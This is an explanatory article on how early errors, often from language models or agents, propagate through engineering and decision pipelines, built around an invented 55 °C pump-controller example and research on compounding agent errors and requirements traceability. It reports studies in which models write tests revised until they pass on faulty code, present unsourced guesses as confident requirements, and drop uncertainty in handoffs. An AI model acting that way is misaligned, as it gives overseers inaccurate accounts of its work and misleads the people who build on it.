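# Tracing how early AI errors travel through engineering and decision pipelines

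## How later work comes to depend on an early error

People usually do large pieces of technical or official work in stages, each starting from what the earlier ones produced. This sequence is called a pipeline. A software or electronics project typically runs from a concept note (a page or two on what the product is for) to requirements, design, code, tests and release. In an office that prepares decisions, the stages are finding material, summarizing it, and using the summary to write a briefing for the person who decides. Passing output from one stage to the next is called a handoff.

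Engineering and decision pipelines work because people at the late stages build on earlier work instead of starting over. A tester works from the requirements and a minister from the briefing, and neither has time to read all the documents behind them. As a result, competent people who never saw where a false or unsupported statement came from can end up basing a great deal of later work on it.

Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write at all of these stages. Some work as agents, which carry out a task over several steps, using tools and reading the results. An orchestrator is the agent that assigns work to other agents and assembles what they return. A team of agents can run through a whole pipeline with no person involved at any handoff, and the chance that a false assumption enters tends to grow with the number of steps. Errors spread in the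 same way before language models existed, and the process is easiest to see in a project where people still do most of the work.

### An invented example: the 55 °C controller

In this invented example, with invented figures, a company is building an electronic controller for the pumps at a desert site. An engineer gives a language model the concept note and asks for a list of requirements, which are statements of what a system must do or withstand. People design and test the system against them. The concept note doesn't mention temperature, but the model's draft includes the line "the controller shall operate up to 55 °C", with no source. In summer, the steel cabinet at the site reaches 70 °C.

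The design team starts work from the line without asking about it. The chip gives off 15 watts, and its maker allows it to reach 100 °C. With the surrounding air at 55 °C, the chip can be at most 100 − 55 = 45 degrees hotter than the air, so the heat sink may allow a rise of at most 45 ÷ 15 = 3 degrees per watt. The thermal engineer orders a heat sink that just meets this limit (a real design would add a margin). The team also relies on the 55 °C figure when it chooses the 100 °C chip over a more expensive version that tolerates 125 °C. The test engineer runs the controller for four days in a chamber set to 55 °C, and it passes. The safety argument, the document that sets out why the system is safe enough to use, now includes the sentence: "Testing has shown that the controller works at its maximum operating temperature."

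At 70 °C, the same heat sink leaves the chip at 70 + 45 = 115 °C, fifteen degrees over its limit, even though each person downstream calculated correctly.

The origin of an error is the stage at which it first entered, here the requirements draft. The symptom is the point at which the error becomes visible as a wrong result, such as the pumps stopping on a July afternoon. Propagation distance is how far the error travels from its origin before someone notices it, and it needs a unit. An error that passes from requirements through design, testing and the safety argument to operation has travelled four stages, which might take sixteen months. If someone queries the figure at the design review, the distance is one stage and the symptom never occurs.

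Within a single agent's run, an error's propagation distance is naturally measured in steps, each consisting of one piece of reasoning and one action. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository failed without any message. The agent continued as if the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to the repository it had never entered. The propagation distance was 21 steps, which is long by the standards of the paper's collection.

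### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust, has more exact terms for this. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three that everyday speech mixes up. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. In the controller, the fault is the 55 °C figure, by now built into the heat sink and the choice of chip. It stays dormant while the cabinet is cool. When a hot afternoon activates it, the chip's temperature of 115 °C is the error and the stopping of the pumps is the failure.

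Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never show outside the system, because something overwrites them or unplanned redundancy absorbs them. If the cheaper chip had been out of stock, the team would have bought the 125 °C version, and probably nobody would have learned that the figure was wrong.

Their account of propagation applies well to stages of work as well as machines. When component A delivers a wrong result to component B, A has failed, and that failure is an external fault for B. So the requirements stage failed when it handed over the 55 °C line, and the line was a fault for the design stage. "Early error" is a looser term for any false or unsupported statement, or wrong choice, that enters at a stage whose output later stages use, and most early errors are faults in the strict vocabulary.

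Under these definitions, the controller failed even though it met its specification, a point people tend to dispute after such an incident. Avižienis and colleagues define failure against the system's purpose, and the written description of that purpose can itself be faulty. They list "unwarranted assumptions" among the ways this happens, and they count omissions in the description of the place of use as faults too. They also name development tools as a source of faults, a category that fairly describes a language model that drafts requirements.

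*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional integrity checks show only that a stored item has not been altered or damaged. A false statement in an agent's memory can pass these checks, so someone has to examine its source and meaning to detect the error. In the usual route the paper describes, a retrieved statement introduces a false assumption, memory preserves it, another agent reuses it, and an action based on it changes an outside system. Restoring the agent's own state does not undo that change.

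### Four ways an error spreads

Later work can take in an early error by copying it, calculating from it, restating it in confident prose, or using it as the standard for a check. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) illustrates the first three routes, and comes close to the fourth, with four agents that write a financial analysis in sequence. The first agent records Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The second copies that figure and computes a yearly increase of 8.3%. The third writes that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. The fourth, a reviewer with no source documents, can check only whether the text is consistent with itself, and approves it because it is.

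Copying an error leaves the most evidence of where it went. A search of the controller project's files for "55" will find the requirement, the test procedure and whatever else repeats the number. But a newcomer who sees the same figure in three documents may well think that three people have confirmed it.

An error is harder to find once it has been used in a calculation. The order for the heat sink lists 3 °C per watt but no air temperature, so a search for "55" misses it. To connect the order to the requirement, someone must have the thermal calculation and know that it was based on the requirement. One wrong input can also affect several results, which then look like separate facts.

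When results are passed on in prose, the doubt about them goes missing. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that handoffs between agents transmit decisions without the uncertainty behind them. An agent that almost chose a different option can pass on the same search query or figure as one that never hesitated, so the receiver treats a fragile choice as settled. This is mainly a position paper, but in its experiments the receiving models were less overconfident when the handoff included a signal of uncertainty. Summaries written for people carry the same risk. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark on clinical text, includes a measure of cases in which a model drops the word that marked a finding as uncertain and rewrites the finding as definite. In the Boeing example, the prose also added a cause for the increase, which makes a reader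 less likely to ask whether the increase happened.

An error is especially troublesome when it becomes the standard for a later check, because passing the check then looks like evidence that the error is correct. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 past code changes from three open-source projects, planted faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a language model write new tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the generated tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version, so they enforced the fault as expected behaviour. Only 2.4–4.8% exposed the fault, and most of the others gave no useful signal. The imbalance arises because these tools revise a test until it passes on the code they are given, and usually discard one that keeps failing. The researchers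 kept the failing tests in order to count them. The planted faults were small artificial changes, so the percentages may differ for real bugs. When someone later corrects a fault that a test enforces, the test fails, and they have to work out whether the test or the correction is wrong.

The chamber test at 55 °C is a milder case. A controller built for 70 °C would also pass it, so passing does not show whether the design is right, but the result still counts as a pass in the safety argument.

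### Why nothing sounds an alarm

When a program tries to open a file that does not exist, the software normally raises an exception, which interrupts the work and reports what went wrong and where. A false sentence from a language model raises no exception. It has the same grammar, layout and tone as a true one, and an incorrect value such as 55 °C is still a valid temperature.

Agents, too, respond much more to explicit errors than to wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) interfered with the tools that six models were using, over 1,920 trials on 24 tasks. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a well-formed but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20–60% or a list with an item missing, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure overstates detection, since the agents also reported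 a problem in 26.8% of the trials where Kraishan had changed nothing. Models that reason at length before answering noticed less than their counterparts that don't, and a line in the prompt asking the agent to check each result made no difference to detection. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates may have changed since. The mechanism seems less likely to have gone away, because a plausible value gives little sign that it is wrong.

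Singh and Pawar found the same limit when they asked several models to find planted errors without the source documents. The models caught 71–98% of the altered percentages, which were often absurd, but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts. The Boeing figure is about 13% too high, which would still look plausible to a reader of company accounts. The figure of 55 °C is also plausible, and further reasoning cannot determine the temperature of a particular steel cabinet.

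An early error often goes unquestioned because nobody saw a decision being made. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, examined model-written code for 180 deliberately ambiguous programming tasks and found an average of 3.8 unstated assumptions per task, and never fewer than two. One login system stored passwords with MD5, an obsolete method, and code like that passes every functional test. Wu argues that moving from requirements to design to code gave people a chance at each step to notice what was still undecided, whereas a model goes straight from the request to the code and fills the gaps silently. Models rarely ask for clarification when a prompt is unclear, according to *DevIntent* (2026), a study of code that passes its tests but violates what the developer wanted. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that model-written requirements may also look plausible while being incomplete,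 ambiguous, hard to verify or inconsistent with existing constraints.

Most of what a model drafts may be sound, but that doesn't make review easier. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a human reviewer judged that 7 of 114 generated requirements (6.1%) described something the software did not do. The reviewer could check those requirements against the code, but there is no code to check for the temperature of a cabinet in the desert. Someone who has just read thirty reasonable lines also has no particular reason to question the thirty-first.

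People pass on assumptions too. An engineer could have typed 55 °C from memory of the last project. Having a person review the work at the handoff may not catch the error either. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the problem. One difference between people and models is that a colleague who typed the number can usually tell you where it came from, while a model may give a reason that had nothing to do with it.

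Records and checks can help catch an early error if they cover where a requirement came from. A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. The controller project could have linked every requirement to a passed test and still sent the wrong controller to the desert. A provenance record shows which inputs, people, models and tools produced an item. For the 55 °C requirement, it would have shown a model's draft based on a concept note that gave no temperature. A gate is a check at a handoff that can stop or correct what goes on to the next stage. If the gate before design had rejected any number without a source, someone would have had to call the site and ask how hot the cabinet gets. A gate after testing that checked only whether the controller had passed would have let it through.

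## Calculating how errors accumulate over many steps

In a project with thirty requirements, an early error can occur at any of thirty points, and an agent's run may have hundreds of such points. A simple formula gives the chance that no error occurs at any of them, and people often cite it to argue that long AI work must fail. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every error is fatal and that the error rate never changes. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and some of the ways they fail make long work more likely to succeed than the formula predicts.

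### The basic formula

Suppose a task has n steps, a language model gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If p is 95%, about 950 of 1,000 runs are correct after the first step. Of those, 95% get through the second, which leaves about 902. Each further step multiplies the number of correct runs by p, so the chance of finishing without an error is pⁿ.

If errors are independent, a 20-step task with 95% accuracy per step has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of finishing without an error. For 100 steps at 99%, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The results are close because both tasks average one error per run (20 × 0.05 and 100 × 0.01). As long as errors are rare at each step, the average number of errors per run determines roughly how many runs are error-free. With an average of one error, about 37% of runs have none, compared with about 14% for two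 and 5% for three.

The same arithmetic applies to a list of requirements. At the 6.1% error rate from *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, a list of thirty would contain 1.8 false requirements on average, and only about 15% of such lists would contain no false requirements.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to calculate how long a task can be for a given chance of success. This gives n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p), where n is the number of steps, s is the success rate you want and p is the chance of getting each step right. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the more accurate one can do tasks ten times as long.

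### Adding a chance of repair

Let q be the chance of an error at each step (so q = 1 − p), and let r be the chance that the agent or a reviewer repairs the error before it does harm. A step ruins the task only if an error occurs and nobody repairs it, which has probability q(1 − r). The chance of success over n steps is therefore (1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ. If 5% of steps have errors and 80% of those errors are repaired, 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of steps have an unrepaired error, and a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 36% without repairs. If a gate makes the repairs, 1 − r is its escape probability.

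A model that makes errors on 5% of steps and fixes 80% of those errors has the same success rate at every task length as one that makes errors on 1% of steps and fixes none.

This version gives each error one chance of repair, but some errors stay repairable for longer. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 20% chance of recovering at each later step. As the task gets longer, its chance of being right levels off at 0.20 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 80%, whereas under the basic formula it would fall towards zero.

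An agent that finds it has been writing files in the wrong folder can move them, so the second version is reasonable for that kind of error. But nothing in the project's documents contradicts the 55 °C requirement, so r stays close to zero until someone asks about the site, and by then the company may have bought the heat sinks.

### Errors that come in clusters

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. In practice mistakes cluster. If a model misreads the concept note as describing an indoor product, it may get the temperature, humidity and dust protection all wrong.

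Clustering makes a run more likely to be free of errors. Take two steps with a 10% chance of error each. If the errors are independent, both steps are right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If the errors always occur together, both steps are right 90% of the time. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but fewer runs contain errors when they cluster. In general, if each step has a probability q of error, the chance that both succeed is (1 − q)² plus the covariance between the errors, which is positive when they tend to coincide.

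Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach a different conclusion. They ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, which would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. They count a medium task as two short ones and a long task as about four. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 0.758⁴ = 33.0% for long tasks, but the model completed 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo on medium tasks, the formula predicts 28.6%, but the model completed 12.1%. Khanal and colleagues infer that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent, because an agent that has gone wrong tends not to recover.

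Those are two of the worst cases. Applying the same fourth-power rule to all ten models gives this:

| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
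| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted. At medium length, six did worse, one of them by a fraction of a point. Many of the gaps could be due to chance, since the success rates have margins of error of up to ten points either way, though Mistral 24B's could not. The factor of four is also approximate. It fits the software examples, which go from 4–6 steps to 15–25, but some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight tool calls.

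So these results don't show that long tasks fail faster than the formula predicts, and clustered errors wouldn't explain faster failure if they did. Positively correlated errors raise the chance of a clean run, whereas the paper's appendix derives a lower one. An agent's tendency to stay wrong matters only where it might otherwise have recovered, so it belongs in r.

Errors also cluster when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the rest, for an average of 1%. Over 100 steps, it completes all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 57% overall. Using the average rate in the formula gives 37%, which underestimates the overall success rate and greatly overestimates the rate on hard tasks.

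### When a model's own mistakes are in view

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The main test used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, the chance of a run without mistakes would not have dropped below half until turn 69.

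To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the latest number correctly to the previous total, so an inherited wrong total did not count against it. When the history was all correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even for the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

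The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering each turn. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct results, or because they worked out each turn afresh; the reasoning the researchers read did not refer back to earlier answers. Telling models to recheck their totals was much less effective. It helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available for the conversation. Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in one reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432, while large models that answered directly failed beyond about six.

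It is less clear how far this protects a real project. In the adding task, the conversation still contains everything needed to work out the right total, which isn't true of the 55 °C requirement. Reasoning also didn't help the agents in Kraishan's experiment notice wrong values. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on general assistant questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks. These are judgements by eye and can't establish that the earlier mistake caused the later ones.

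Self-conditioning starts only after the first error, so it doesn't change the chance of an error-free run. It affects how much else goes wrong after that, which may matter more to the people downstream.

Reasoning does not make the error rate constant either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, chains of 24 simple calculations and the same chains extended to 48. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Repeats with new chains gave gaps of 9.5 to 14 percentage points, and a second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a gap of 31.5 points between chains of 48 and 96. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

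When Zhao set steps 25–48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the error rate dropped back to the level of a short task. This is a good reason to divide long work into stages, provided someone has verified each stage's starting value.

### What the figure of 17.2 measures

Agents working in a team may catch one another's errors or add to them. The most quoted figures come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a single agent with four ways of organizing a team, in 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The paper reports that errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked independently and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. The figure was 4.4 times in centralized teams, where an orchestrator assigns the work and checks what comes back.

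The 17-fold figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks, and 17 times that is far more than 100%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also proves that if an error by any one of n independent agents spoils the result, and all the agents err equally often, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. The teams in the 260 combinations had at most four agents, so under these assumptions they could fail at most four times as often.

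Kim and colleagues call their measure "trace-level" amplification. It uses the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra computational work coordination failures cause. They also define a simple ratio of failure rates, which they put at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Ratios calculated from their average success rates are similar or smaller. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate, and centralized teams failed 53.7%, about the same as the single agent.

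The larger figures didn't help predict success either. In the paper's statistical analysis, amplification had no detectable effect of its own (p = 0.658). The researchers gave each arrangement a single amplification value for all six benchmarks, so the analysis had little chance of separating amplification's effect from that of the arrangements' other differences.

The paper's counts of factual errors are more useful for planning a pipeline. Teams whose members or orchestrator checked the work made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Whether that improved the final result depended on the task. Centralized teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where several agents can research different parts at once, but 50.3% lower on a planning task in which each step depends on the last.

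### Does an agent have a half-life?

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so the research nonprofit METR measures their length by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. It then fits a curve to an agent's success rate against task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

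Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's early results follow the basic formula, with minutes of human work in place of steps. An agent would then have the same chance of failing in each minute (a constant hazard rate), and its 50% horizon would be a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

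Under the proposal, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough given the noise, and suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed and that agents recovered poorly from mistakes. He called the evidence suggestive and did not formally test the fit.

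People did better on long tasks than a half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts about 0.4% success at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the data may mix stronger and weaker people.

Agents' failure rates also turned out to fall as a task goes on. Zhao cites an analysis by Hamilton (2026) that fitted Weibull curves, a standard way to describe lifetimes. Their shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it declines. Hamilton found values of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. Ord has since changed his mind and thinks an agent's hazard rate probably falls during a task.

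Zhao shows that a falling failure rate across runs can't establish that individual tasks become safer at later steps. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the others. At the first step, 1% of all runs fail. After 100 steps, most runs of the hard tasks have failed, so the surviving runs are mostly of easy ones. Only about 0.2% of the survivors fail at the next step, even though the error rate on each task is unchanged.

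Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the two explanations, because they show how much tasks differ. When Zhao reanalysed METR's data this way, no model showed clear evidence of a declining rate, and the estimates for several of the strongest models suggested a rising one. These estimates describe rates within a task only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as those of a short one, which was not the case in the experiment with 24 and 48 calculations.

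### Fewer errors or better recovery

Agents now complete tasks that they would almost always fail according to the basic formula with early 2025 error rates. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes were a true half-life, that model would complete a task of this length about once in 27,000 attempts. METR changed its set of tasks between the two estimates, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

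Time horizons have also been growing faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that they recently grew about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. METR now has trouble finding tasks that are long enough. Its current suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the suite as nearly saturated, and stronger models have come out since.

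Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was much shorter, at 1 hour 3 minutes, so anyone who needs the work to be right most of the time could hand over far less than a day of it. That is about one fourteenth (0.07) of its 50% horizon, far below the ratio of 0.32 that a constant hazard across all tasks would give. According to Zhao's analysis, when the 80% horizon on METR's type of curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

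If we take the 50% time horizons as half-lives, the rate of harmful errors per minute of human work, q(1 − r) in the formula with repair, fell by a factor of about 15 between the two models. The newer model would have the same time horizon whether it made one fifteenth as many errors, made just as many and repaired 93% of them, or made a third as many and repaired 80%.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that recovery is the main problem, and that finding an agent's first error matters more than making errors rarer, because an agent can't recover from an error it can't see. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that both error rates and recovery have improved. Larger models made fewer mistakes when given a correct history, and reasoning stopped old mistakes from causing new ones. But the researchers scored only the next addition, so their results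 don't show how often a model went back and corrected a wrong total.

Separating q from r requires looking inside the runs. Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether a run is still correct at fixed checkpoints. If a run is wrong at a checkpoint and right at the end, the agent has recovered. Researchers can also use annotated logs to measure directly how often errors and repairs occur, and they can test repair by planting an error on purpose (a seeded error) instead of waiting for a natural one.

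Metavert notes that METR's tasks concentrate on software partly because agents can check their own work there. Some of the improvement in METR's results may therefore come from agents fixing errors that crashes and failed tests reveal. For work without such signals, such as drafting requirements, it is safer to plan with the error rate before repair.

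## Recording the source of every requirement and assumption

A wrong number in a requirements draft doesn't show up as a crash or a failed test, so the easiest way to catch it is to ask where each number came from before anyone designs to it. Engineers were trying to keep track of these sources long before language models existed, a practice called requirements traceability.

### Before and after the requirements document

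*An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) divides a requirement's life at the point where it enters the requirements specification (RS), the document that lists what the product must do. Pre-RS traceability covers what came before, such as the interview, measurement or law behind the requirement and the discussions that shaped it. Post-RS traceability covers what follows, as people turn the requirement into a design, code and tests. In the controller project, someone could have traced the 55 °C requirement forward to the heat sink and the chamber test, but not back to the desert, because it wasn't based on conditions there.

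The two researchers spent a year investigating why engineers still complained about traceability when so many tools promised it. They reviewed over 100 tools and gathered evidence from more than 100 practitioners, 37 of them in focus groups at five sites of a British company. The tools mainly helped engineers trace requirements after they entered the specification. But most of the problems that people blamed on poor traceability came from missing or inadequate records of what happened before then. People using or maintaining a specification often had to reconstruct how others had produced it, which was expensive and prone to error.

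Better tools alone would not have fixed this, because the people who could record a requirement's origin are seldom the ones who later need it. They tend to regard the work as optional, and their interest drops further once somebody signs off the document. Those who need the information end up asking colleagues, which does not work for the 55 °C line because the engineer who requested the draft never thought about temperature.

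Thirty years later, Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024) analysed 77 papers in *A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* and found that companies still commonly trace requirements to their origins only when regulations for safety-critical systems require it, partly because the effort seems too high. Researchers have proposed many techniques but have evaluated few of them in industrial projects. DOT&E's *Requirements Rationale*, guidance from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, notes that requirements documents sometimes give no operational reason for a threshold, so testers can't judge what failing to meet it would mean.

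### What the standards ask for

The international standard for this work is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018). It defines traceability as documenting both the upward path to a requirement's source and the downward path to the requirements that follow from it. *Stakeholder Requirements Definition*, by Faisandier, Roedler and colleagues, adapts an earlier edition of the standard and lists where the upward path may end: a documented statement of need from a stakeholder (anyone with an interest in the system), a higher-level requirement, or another source such as a design study. A saved conversation with a language model does not qualify as any of these sources, even though it is a document.

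Links between levels are not enough either. INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, quotes a rule from the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 that every safety requirement must refer to its source at the next level up. A project can follow that rule at every level below the top, but the 55 °C line is at the top of the controller project's documents. Links from the heat sink and the test procedure would therefore lead to a number with no recorded source.

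The 2018 standard also separates two checks that are easy to confuse. Requirements verification confirms that the requirements are well formed, while requirements validation confirms that they define the system the stakeholders want. "The controller shall operate up to 55 °C" would pass verification because it is short, measurable and testable, but it would fail validation because asking the people at the site would show that it isn't what they need.

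In *System Requirements Definition*, Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan recommend a rationale field that includes any assumptions and "the source of numbers". Their example is a coffee maker with brewing temperatures of 96 °C and 100 °C, each ±2 °C, and a rationale that attributes the values to consumer surveys and safety regulations. This helps a lot, but a reviewer still couldn't look the numbers up, because the entry doesn't name the survey or the regulation. A usable entry gives the document, version and page, or the person and date.

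Katz and colleagues also describe two placeholders. Engineers write TBD ("to be determined") where they don't know a value, and TBR ("to be resolved") beside a value they don't yet trust. Each placeholder needs an owner and a plan for removing it, preferably before much design work depends on it. A NASA checklist includes keeping a complete list of them with the requirements. An engineer who doesn't know the cabinet temperature writes TBD, so everyone can see that the value is missing. If a model fills in a plausible number instead, readers no longer have that warning.

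### Is a model's guess a derived requirement?

Some legitimate requirements have no source above them. For example, a team might choose a processor that needs a timer to restart it when it hangs, although no customer asked for a timer. DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities use when approving airborne software, calls these derived requirements, meaning that they either do not trace directly to a higher-level requirement or specify behaviour beyond it. Developers must identify them, give the reason for each one and pass them to the people responsible for the wider system, including those who assess its safety. The software team can't see the whole aircraft, so it may not realise that a function that looks harmless in the code creates a hazard elsewhere. Hardware AI Review's *What Is ARP4754A?* describes a similar rule in the guideline for developing whole aircraft systems.

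The same phrase means nearly the opposite in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, where a derived requirement follows from higher-level ones and has a "parent". A project that uses both standards should record which meaning it has chosen.

DO-178C depends heavily on this exchange with the safety team. A report published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, set out the standard's implicit safety argument and found that it relies on sound system requirements and a separate safety process. Software can therefore comply with the standard and still implement a system requirement that was wrong from the start.

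Teams could reasonably treat any value supplied by a model as a derived requirement until someone finds its source. The 55 °C figure fits the DO-178C definition because it traces to nothing in the concept note. Aviation teams already know how to carry out the duties that come with this classification. An engineer who had to write down the reason for 55 °C would discover that there wasn't one, and someone looking for hazards would see the figure before the design team did.

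But a derived requirement normally records a design decision, such as adding a restart timer, while 55 °C is a claim about how hot a steel cabinet gets in the local weather, which the team can't decide. A safety engineer would probably ask whether operating at 55 °C creates a hazard, conclude that it doesn't, and approve the line. Finding the real problem requires knowing the temperature at the site, which is in none of the project's documents. A full specification might also send the safety team dozens of guesses to skim, since Wu found an average of 3.8 unstated assumptions in model-written code for a single small task. Derived requirements may also stay in the approved set for good, so a guess labeled as one could become an accepted requirement without being checked against any measurement.

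The label therefore seems a poor fit for a guess about the world. It is better to call the value an assumption, keep it out of the approved requirements, and tell the safety team about any assumption that could affect a hazard. Teams that follow NASA's software handbook can identify these assumptions easily, because the handbook already requires links between requirements and system hazards for most classes of software. If the company later decides to sell a controller rated for 55 °C and refuse hotter sites, the figure becomes a true derived requirement, with a reason and someone who made the decision.

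### How often models fill the gaps

Asking a model for a complete list of requirements encourages it to fill in every line, including those it has no information about. Nobody asked the model how hot the cabinet gets, but it supplied a temperature because lists like this usually contain one.

Instructions can reduce the guessing only if they are specific. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people with some training in requirements work used the free version of ChatGPT-4o to write a small Python program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether resources could meet a set of requests. A third could prompt the model however they liked. Another third first filled in a short template with headings for the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer template that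 also asked for conditions that must always hold, behaviour the program must never show, edge cases and rules for breaking ties.

On 33 hidden tests per task, the short template reduced failures by 8.7% compared with free prompting, and the long one reduced them by 47.2%. Failures caused by unsupported assumptions fell by 59.5%. The short template included "List any assumptions about the system", which evidently did little. People can't list an assumption they haven't noticed making, but they have to choose when asked what should happen if two meeting times are equally good.

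The experiment's design may explain some of the improvement. The researchers sorted the hidden tests into categories that closely match the long template's headings, so people who used the template could partly see what the tests would cover. The tasks were also tiny, and the model is now old. The overlap between the template and the tests is less of a problem for another result. People without the long template overestimated how correct their code was by about 23 percentage points, while those who used it wrote better code and judged it more cautiously.

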